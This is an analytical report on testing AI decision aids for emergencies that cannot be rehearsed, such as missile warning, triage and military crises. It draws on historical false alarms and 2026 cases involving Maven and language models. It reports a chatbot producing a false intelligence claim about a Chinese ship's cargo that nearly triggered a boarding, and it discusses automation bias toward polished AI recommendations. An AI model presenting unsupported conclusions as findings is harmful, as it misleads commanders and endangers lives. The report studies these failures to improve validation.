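# Validating AI decision aids for emergencies that cannot be rehearsed

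## What these decision aids do and why the real event cannot be staged

A decision aid is a system that gives a person an assessment, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Banks and weather services have used such systems for decades, and they can usually check how good the advice was because they see many thousands of loan and weather outcomes a year. Some newer aids, many of them built on AI, are meant for emergencies that provide almost no such feedback. Their developers cannot wait for enough real cases to accumulate and cannot safely stage their own.

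The problem is sharpest in three settings. In missile warning, satellites and radars detect what looks like a launch, and officers have minutes to judge whether it is real. In a disaster with more casualties than medics, someone has to decide whom to treat first, a process called triage. In a military crisis between states, leaders want to know what the adversary will do and which options they still have.

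### Four roles

An aid can do four different jobs in these settings, and they differ a good deal in how hard they are to test.

Sensor checking is the easiest function to test. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software could search sensor readings for unusual patterns, so that an operator can tell a faulty instrument from an attack. A tester can break a sensor on purpose, or feed it bad data, and see whether the software flags the fault. The tester knows the right answer because they caused the fault.

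Fusing information means combining many feeds into one picture of what is happening now. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting, drew on 179 data sources in one regional command in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Maven shows the result on a single map. Each item on the map is a claim about the present, such as that a missile launcher is at a certain location, so testers can place known objects on a range and check whether the map shows them correctly. But one feed may be out of date, or two may contradict each other, and no test programme can cover every combination of 179 sources in every kind of weather and jamming.

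Forecasting is harder still. Phua (2026), in *AI and Military Decision-Making*, separates detecting activity from interpreting it, and uses China's May 2024 exercises around Taiwan as an example. Taiwan could report the ships and aircraft, but while governments considered how to respond, it remained unclear whether the exercises were political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. A forecast of intent can be checked at most once, after the event, and the check is much less useful if anyone has acted on the forecast. If an aid predicts an attack, the threatened state mobilises and no attack comes, the forecast may have been wrong, or the mobilisation may have deterred the attacker.

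Recommending action is the most demanding role. It implies that one course is better than the alternatives, whose outcomes nobody observes. If medics follow an aid's ranking and the second casualty on the list dies, there is no record of what would have happened in the reverse order. A recommendation also contains a judgement about what matters, which sensors cannot measure, such as how much risk to soldiers a commander should accept to spare civilians.

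Real products combine these roles. A Maven user can select an object the software has detected, compare aircraft or weapons by distance and time to strike, and order the strike, all in one interface. A recommendation can be wrong because the software evaluated the options poorly or because a sensor three steps earlier was faulty. Testing the last step on clean inputs will not find the second kind of error.

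### Four obstacles

"Cannot be rehearsed" covers several difficulties that are worth keeping apart, since a method that gets round one may do nothing about another.

The event may be rare. Engineers use the word *demand* for one occasion on which a safety system is needed for real, and this report counts each missile alert or mass-casualty event as a demand. When there are few demands, there is little evidence for judging how well a decision aid performs. The record for missile warning is also one-sided, because no early-warning system has ever faced a real nuclear missile attack. It includes false alarms but no occasion on which a system could have missed an attack.

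Staging the event may be unsafe or unethical. A state can fire a test missile past its own radars, but it cannot safely let its commanders believe that a large attack is under way, because they might respond. If it tells them beforehand, they will not feel the fear and doubt that a real alert would bring. In triage, staging the event would be unethical, because no one may injure sixty people to see how well an aid ranks them, or withhold treatment from half of a group of casualties to find out whether the ranking was right.

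Emergencies are often both rare and too dangerous to stage, but some are only one or the other. Researchers may not induce cardiac arrest for a test, yet it is common enough that hospitals have plenty of records. A large bird is unlikely to strike a jet engine on any one flight, but manufacturers stage such strikes on the ground.

Competent people also disagree about the right answer to some decisions. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, built its In the Moment programme around such cases in triage, as its *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains. Staging more disasters would not remove this obstacle, because the right answers would still be disputed.

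Finally, the adversary or the situation may be new. A missile may have an infrared signature that no library contains, and an opponent who learns how an aid works can arrange forces to mislead it. In such cases, even a long record of past events is less useful because those events no longer resemble the next one.

The obstacles do not fall equally on the three settings:

| Setting | Event is rare | Staging is unsafe or unethical | Experts disagree on the answer | Adversary or situation is new |
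|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | Yes | Yes | Partly: whether missiles are in flight is a fact, what the launch means may be disputed | Yes |
| Mass-casualty triage | Partly: the injuries are common, the overload is not | Yes | Yes, in the hard cases | Partly: bodies stay the same, weapons and conditions change |
| Military crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Triage aids have the best prospects for validation because hospitals treat the same kinds of wounds every day and record patients' outcomes. Aids for military crises face all four obstacles in full, and they are also the aids that most often have to forecast and recommend.

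### The terms of the argument

Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which shows that it does what is needed in real use. For example, in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the US military, invited proposals for AI software to identify missile and space threats. DIU's solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires the software to display data within five seconds of its arrival. Timing the software can verify that it meets this limit but can't validate it, because validation requires showing that the alerts will be right when a hostile state launches something unfamiliar.

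To score an aid, a tester must compare its output with a reference answer, often called ground truth. This answer can come from outcomes (the suspected missile turned out to be a weather rocket), from experts (three trauma surgeons agreed that this patient should go first), or from a rule (the triage protocol puts anyone with this breathing rate in the top category). These sources can conflict, as when a casualty whom the protocol ranked low dies within the hour.

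A false alarm reports a danger that is not there, and a missed alarm fails to report one that is. The two errors have separate names because they do different kinds of harm. In medical triage, overtriage ranks a casualty as more urgent than the injuries warrant and so occupies a surgeon whom someone else needed. Undertriage ranks a casualty as less urgent than the injuries warrant and may leave a treatable person to die. A single accuracy figure does not show how many errors of each kind an aid makes. An aid that never reported an attack would have been right on every day of the nuclear age so far, but it would be useless because it would miss a real attack.

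In a representative test, the cases resemble the real demands in every respect that affects the aid's errors. Photographs of single patients in good light, for example, do not represent a dark street full of dust and wounded people. The test's users must also resemble the real ones. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that standard AI benchmarks treat differences in how people phrase questions and act on the outputs as noise, even though these differences help determine whether a deployment succeeds. They are discussing ordinary workplaces, where an organisation can at least observe people using the system. For an emergency aid, nobody can produce the conditions that the test most needs to represent.

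Automation bias is a user's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a medic might walk past a casualty whose lips are turning blue because the aid ranked the casualty as stable. Language models may make this bias worse. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that these models write articulate recommendations, with precise coordinates and ranked targets, and that this polish can lead users to defer to the recommendations more than the content deserves.

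### What is in use in 2026

The largest deployment is Maven, which the data company Palantir now builds. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 with software to find objects in drone video. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The US air campaign against Iran began during that period, on 28 February. Maven supported the planning of the campaign, in which US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days.

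By then the system included large language models, with Anthropic's Claude added in late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders could use the system with Claude to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and draw up new lists after reviewing damage reports, all within minutes. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said that language models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Language models have thus moved Maven from fusing information into forecasting and recommending. The campaign also used xAI's model Grok, which supported strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn Pentagon statement reported in IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*.

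Nearly all of the many figures officials have released about this use measure volume or speed. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Maven processed about 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models handle, in a day at its peak. An earlier assessment of US Army exercises found that about 20 people with Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. These figures don't show how many of Maven's recommendations were correct. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, argued at the AI+Expo conference that human and machine should check each other's mistakes, according to Breaking Defense, but the military has published no error rate from the campaign. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that a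 military that does not assess the effects of its AI-supported operations cannot tell whether the tools make things better or worse. These questions remain relevant after a strike on a school in Minab, whose link to AI remains unclear, and a false AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship, which Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

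The models inside such a system also change. After Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon moved to replace Claude. On 1 May 2026 it increased the number of AI vendors for its most secret networks from one to eight, under a policy that calls for adopting new models within 30 days of release. Palantir says its software can run on many models, which is convenient for buyers. But test results for one model provide little evidence about the errors of the next, even if the officer using the system sees the same screen.

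Other aids are at earlier stages. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on another tool for the recommending role. The missile-threat software that DIU wants would fuse radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports, predict how threats will behave, and issue alerts with confidence scores. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, links the demand for it to overworked operators who must quickly allocate scarce interceptor missiles. The solicitation makes the five-second limit a requirement, but lists the ability to validate performance against "representative operational test cases" among the features that would distinguish a bid. It gives no source for representative cases of a large missile attack.

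A narrower project may be easier to test reliably. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Test launches and ordinary air traffic can supply many labelled examples, though none from a real attack.

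Triage systems are still in trials. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports that RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the DARPA Triage Challenge and $1.5 million with drones and four-legged Spot robots. A contest can compare machines under equal conditions, but nobody in it is really dying, and no medic has to live with having passed a dying person by.

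### Human control and the weight of advice

Most governments that own nuclear weapons have said that a human will decide whether to use them, which may make good advice seem less important. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the Arms Control Association last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements in favour of human control over nuclear use from seven of the nine states that possess or probably possess nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The list does not include Israel or North Korea.

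The statements differ in scope. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" covers the warning and analysis that come before an order. India's statement covers the decisions themselves. Russia says human involvement and judgement play a decisive role. China says humans must bear ultimate responsibility. Pakistan says it supports the principle and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. The seven states have not agreed on a definition of human control or on limits for AI tools in nuclear operations. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that governments have found it easy to disavow a launch by algorithm but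 have not formally committed to renouncing one. In *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, Lederer (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference at which 75 states called on 4 December 2026 for nuclear weapons to stay under human control.

Even under a binding rule, the advice would have a great deal of influence. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the gravest nuclear risks from AI may come from systems that speed up decisions and shape what commanders believe, even if no machine ever holds launch authority. A president with ten minutes to decide cannot inspect raw radar returns. If the screen reports a confirmed launch with 97 per cent confidence, the president still decides, but software has largely framed the question. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear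 nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says that AI can improve strategic warning and speed up decisions, but also adds vulnerabilities that raise the risk of inadvertent escalation.

Most responses to a warning are also much less drastic than launching nuclear weapons. Phua observes that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what an event means, so an early warning can lead them to raise readiness, move forces or consult allies while they are still unsure what is happening. The other side sees some of those moves and may take precautions of its own. A mistaken warning can trigger these steps, and a pledge about who may order the use of nuclear weapons does not cover them.

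## How earlier warning and combat systems performed in real emergencies

In 1979 and 1980, US warning computers displayed Soviet missile attacks that did not exist. The military responded with precautions such as starting bomber engines, launching fighters and sending up the president's airborne command post without the president. Neither these computers nor most of the other systems that have misled people in real emergencies used machine learning. Their failures are still useful for judging newer aids because investigators could often reconstruct what each system showed, who believed it and what earlier testing had left out.

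### Nuclear warning

In the US system, satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars tracked the missile itself some minutes later. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, processed the data and sent its results to three other command posts, including one at the Pentagon and one at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Duty officers there saw a count of incoming missiles.

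On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack of 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. NORAD alerted its interceptor force and ten fighters took off, according to the Archive's collection of declassified documents, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Officers checked with the sensor sites, which had detected nothing, and stood the forces down.

The attack shown on NORAD's live display was a test scenario. NORAD was developing and testing new software on the same computers it used to detect missiles, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Declassified documents show that the simulated attack had moved from a software test into the live display, and nobody could work out how. Newspapers had reported, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander,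 wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

A test meant to improve the system had set off a false alarm. NORAD responded by building a separate test centre for $16 million, which prevented a repeat even though nobody had found out how the mistake happened. The Air Force had accepted the computers only two months before the alarm, although GAO had warned it of serious problems with their development.

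The next alarms had a different cause. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers called NORAD, whose screens showed no missiles. SAC's duty controller sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens also showed submarine-launched missiles.

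Within minutes all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

A failed 46-cent chip caused the false warning. NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them dummy messages, which had the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip was in the equipment that assembled the messages, and when it failed it replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. The computer that analysed the sensor data was working properly, so a test of its analysis would have found nothing wrong. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending out, so its officers could not see the apparent attack that SAC was asking about.

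To find the fault, NORAD modified a program after the first alarm so that it would detect a repeat, then ran the system in the same configuration to see whether the error came back. It did, on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted to President Carter that the modified program did not immediately identify the error. NORAD later gave the dummy message its own format and installed a display of outgoing messages. SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but under most conditions they now had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data first.

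In September 1983, faulty sensor readings caused a false alarm in the Soviet Union. A new satellite system reported one US missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and that he distrusted the system because the military had rushed it into service. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle the designers had not foreseen, and engineers can test only for conditions they foresee. Similarly, in October 1960 a US warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack.

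The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits Petrov's doubt alone with preventing a retaliatory launch. That probably overstates his role, since he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors could check their own radars. But Moscow never published an inquiry, and most of the details come from retired officers' recollections.

### Combat identification

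Warning officers in these cases could check a second set of data. Crews in combat often have less time and fewer other sources to check, and a false alarm can kill a pilot or a planeload of civilians.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks objects around a ship and shows them on screens in its control room. The crew mistook the airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. About seven minutes after take-off the captain fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

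Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found from the system's data tapes that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Aegis had recorded this correctly, but several of the crew had reported the opposite. Fogarty thought that stress and expectation had probably distorted what they read, since they were already in a battle and someone had called out a possible F-14 early on. The system's design made these mistakes easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell a climb from a descent. The friend-or-foe equipment, which picks up identification codes from aircraft, probably stayed pointed at the airport after the airliner had left and picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground.

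The Navy had designed Aegis mainly to defend fleets in the open ocean against massed Soviet aircraft and missiles. A trial built around that threat tests whether the system tracks its targets accurately, and the Vincennes tracks were accurate. To expose the failure, testers would have had to give a frightened crew only a few minutes to decide about an ambiguous aircraft. A better decision was possible with the information available. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, wrote the following year that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat.

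On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system automatically classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to respond. They believed the missile was coming for them and fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado. On 2 April, Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its pilot was also killed.

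The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. Engineers had based them on missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq was thought to have, and a jet descending towards its airfield could meet them. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, which made it harder to ask anyone else about the object. The board noted that the crew reacted quickly and trusted the system, as the Army had trained Patriot crews to do.

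The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. It found that training exercises had repeatedly shown that the friend-or-foe equipment performed poorly, and it could not understand why nobody had fixed it. This suggests that better testing will not be enough if organisations fail to act on the results.

The panel also noted that Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. It engaged all nine missiles successfully. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, however, even a very low rate of misclassification will eventually kill someone, and testers learn little about that rate from a trial full of incoming missiles.

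The Navy repeated the mistake in 2024 with a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes. Late on 21 December, Greenwich time, USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected in time, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jet they hit for an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking the ships that night.

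Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly. The friend-or-foe equipment had been failing intermittently and sometimes displayed stale data. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had performed badly for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly" as a result. A missing friendly marker is grounds for suspicion when the systems work, but it meant very little on Gettysburg. The sailors on watch did not know that the friend-or-foe equipment was faulty. A landing helicopter had also forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the engagement.

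The pilots noticed the error. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", and the strike group's watch officer then let almost five minutes pass without ordering a ceasefire. The crew had targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

Part of the cause was a software problem in how Aegis worked with the friend-or-foe equipment, which the Navy also found on other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults. A longer rehearsal with the whole strike group might have exposed the problem earlier. The group's joint sail lasted two days, and one official complained to investigators that they had ticked items off a list with no chance to retry what didn't work. Gettysburg had spent seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the group. The investigators still held the captain responsible, because the information available to him, taken together, did not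 justify firing.

### Radiation forecasts at Fukushima

Japan's SPEEDI system, a computer model that forecast where the wind would carry radiation from a damaged nuclear plant, failed less visibly. Officials had used its maps in emergency drills. The forecast needed weather data, which were easy to get, and an estimate of how much radioactive material was escaping, which a second system was supposed to supply from the plant's instruments.

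On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the instrument data stopped. Operators ran SPEEDI anyway, assuming a release of one unit per hour. The maps showed which way the plume would travel but not how large a dose people would receive. The government ordered evacuations by distance from the plant instead and did not publish a SPEEDI map until 23 March. By then, some residents of the town of Namie had fled north-west into an area that received some of the heaviest fallout.

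Two official inquiries judged the maps differently. The Japanese government's investigation committee thought they could have helped towns decide when to leave and in which direction. The independent commission that parliament appointed thought forecasts without release data were too unreliable for drawing evacuation zones. Both views can be right, since a map too unreliable for setting a zone's boundary may still be good enough to rule out a road. In 2014 Japan's nuclear regulator stopped relying on SPEEDI for evacuation decisions and turned to radiation measurements.

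The drills had missed the problem because organisers can supply the release data in a drill. In a real accident, the damage that makes the forecast necessary can also disable the instruments that provide its data. Testing the system under a thousand different wind conditions would also have missed the problem if every test included a release figure.

### The Minab school and the Chinese ship

Two incidents from 2026 involve the newer aids. The evidence about these incidents is much weaker than for the older cases because it comes mostly from press reports with anonymous sources.

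On 28 February, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The best-supported findings concern the data. US records listed the building as an Iranian military site, though it had since become a school. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database and the note never reached commanders. These details come from a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its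 entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual input and whose automated replacement is years late. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old.

AI's contribution has not been established. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school as a target, and that some staff at US Central Command had trusted its recommendations too much. If they are right, Maven passed on an error already in its data, and even a perfect method of ranking targets would have done the same.

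It is harder to say whether people would have caught the error without Maven. Bloomberg's sources said the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which leaves fewer chances to notice errors. They also said specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. But staff had looked at the building repeatedly in the years before the war, when they had more time, and left the entry unchanged. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

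The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he were right, that would not establish what role Maven played. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

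An official account could answer some of these questions. The military opened an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them by late October. Central Command has tightened its procedures and started to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI checks may well help, since an automatic comparison with public maps might have flagged the school, but they also give targeting staff another aid whose errors somebody will have to measure.

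CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen, citing four anonymous sources, reported that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in the spring of 2026 after an intelligence report stated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of the sources said that armed personnel were planning to board, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that officials called off the operation after determining that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

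News outlets that relayed the story differ on who did what. In Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The Jerusalem Post reported that a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and Central Command did not immediately comment. US officials told CNN that AI tools and their safety standards vary across the government, so it's hard to know what tests, if any, this chatbot had passed.

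If the account is accurate, this failure differs from the one at Minab, where the database held an outdated fact. The chatbot seems to have supplied a conclusion that the evidence did not support, and commanders then received it as a finding in the intelligence report. The military could easily have tested part of this without staging a crisis, by giving the chatbot a few hundred manifests of known cargoes and counting its mistakes.

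### What the record leaves out

The known cases are a poor sample of all failures because they include only those that someone noticed and made public. NORAD kept no records of false data from its computers and communications equipment before June 1980. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such data might occur two or three times a year. Another false alarm, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds and stayed out of the public record for about three decades. GAO (1985) told Congress that NORAD had addressed the known problems but that false events had not stopped.

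The official counts depend on what they include. Between January 1979 and June 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater count four times in 1979 and 1980 when officers moved to the next stage, a threat assessment conference with more senior people. GAO counts five because it includes 6 June. Nobody has ever convened the final-stage conference, which brings in the president.

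The sample also overrepresents conspicuous failures. The loss of a jet is hard to hide, but a poor recommendation leaves little trace if the commander ignored it or if it made a bad outcome only slightly worse, and good advice rarely prompts an inquiry. The incidents can therefore show how aids fail but not how often. Developers of aircraft collision warnings can estimate this better because they have far more encounters to study.

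Near misses are hard to interpret even when the facts are clear. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had recognised the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. Brown gave Carter the same assurance about human safeguards. GAO, however, wrote that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had complained to Carter about the November 1979 alarm, and Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was disturbed by the "complacency" he saw about such alerts.

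According to the National Security Archive, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials mistook luck for safety. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the false alarms, or if the alarm had come during a serious crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. Sagan also thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a careless individual let the military avoid asking why its design allowed one small fault to look like a war.

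The details favour Sagan on some points. In June 1980 one of the clues was that the numbers made no sense, which was an accident of how the chip failed. The November 1979 data came from a scenario written to resemble an attack, so officers could not count on that clue. The direct sensor data were there by design, and they exposed the error each time. The record is therefore better evidence for the value of an independent second source than for the value of human judgement as such. Vincennes and Gettysburg also had people in their control rooms, and experiments on automation bias give further reason not to assume that a person will catch a machine's mistake. A few correctly handled alarms also prove little statistically.

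Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had preceded it. People who have learned from several false alarms to expect the screen to be wrong may be slower to believe a real warning. No incident has tested this.

### Types of failure

The incidents fall into eight types, though some belong to more than one. For example, Gettysburg's crew misclassified the jets partly because identification data were missing. In five types (contaminated input, component fault, misleading display, missing input and stale data), even if the aid's central calculation had been sound, the user would still have received bad advice or misread good data. A developer who tests only that calculation, on clean and current inputs, would miss all five.

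| Failure type | Incident | What reached the user | Who or what caught it | Why earlier testing missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated input | NORAD, November 1979 | A test scenario that looked like a mass attack | Checks with the sensor sites | NORAD was testing on the live system, which caused the alarm |
| Component fault | NORAD, June 1980 | Random numbers of missiles | Officers who compared displays and sensor data | The analysis computer worked, and nobody monitored outgoing messages |
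| Untested natural conditions | Soviet satellites, 1983; Greenland radar, 1960 | Reflections that looked like missiles | In 1983, a sceptical duty officer | Designers had not foreseen the conditions |
| Misleading display | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Accurate data with no clear sign of a climb | Nobody in time | Trials centred on tracking, not on how a crew under stress reads the screen |
| Faulty classification | Patriot, 2003 | Friendly jets with the label of enemy missiles | Nobody in time | Designers expected many missiles and few friendly aircraft; exercises had exposed the friend-or-foe fault, but nobody fixed it |
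| Missing input | SPEEDI, 2011; USS Gettysburg, 2024 | A plume without a dose; jets without a friendly marker | SPEEDI's operators knew at once; on Gettysburg, the pilots under fire | Drills could supply the missing data; the strike group had trained together too little |
| Stale data | Minab, 2026 | A school on record as a military site | An analyst in 2019, whose note went unseen | Repeated reviews did not correct the database; tests of Maven on this point are not public |
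| Fabricated inference | Chinese ship, 2026 (CNN, from four anonymous sources) | A false claim about nuclear components | Officials or an analyst, before any boarding | Not known |

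## How much failure-free testing would be needed

US officers recognised a handful of false missile alarms in time in 1979 and 1980. For many emergency aids, a short record like this without failures is the best evidence available, but a simple calculation shows that it proves little.

Suppose an aid has an unknown probability p of failing on any one demand. If the demands are independent and representative, the aid has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n of them without a failure. A tester who has seen n clean demands can ask how large p could be before such a run would be surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had a chance of 5% or less, so the tester solves

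(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and gets p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for n above about 30 the answer is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It is an upper bound on p with 95% confidence. If the true p were higher, a clean run this long would occur less than 5% of the time.

If an aid handles five alarms correctly, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 45%. An aid that fails on four alarms in ten still has an 8% chance of handling five in a row. At the same confidence level, showing that an aid fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands takes 2,995 demands without a failure, and showing fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. In 1979 and 1980, the US warning system produced four or five alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference. At that rate, 2,995 alarms would take more than a thousand years.

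False alarms and missed attacks need separate counts. For missed nuclear attacks, n is still zero, so the formula gives no bound, however many false alarms officers have handled correctly.

### Ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago because regulators wanted some aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs. For one program, removing the last bug that kept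 it from meeting the target would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They showed that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failure, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for as long again before failing. An observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. Fixing bugs helps less and less, because those that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a careful tester has to restart the count of failure-free hours after each fix.

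Emergency aids rarely need failure rates as low as one in a billion, because they face so few demands. An aid that fails once in 1,000 demands and faces one demand a year has about a 3% chance of failing in 30 years. Whether 3% is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do, but a laboratory can at least run 2,995 tests. Butler and Finelli noted this exception. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from a million years to 16 days. They added that the tester must also find out whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program. For an aid that interprets an adversary's intentions, checking the answers may be impossible.

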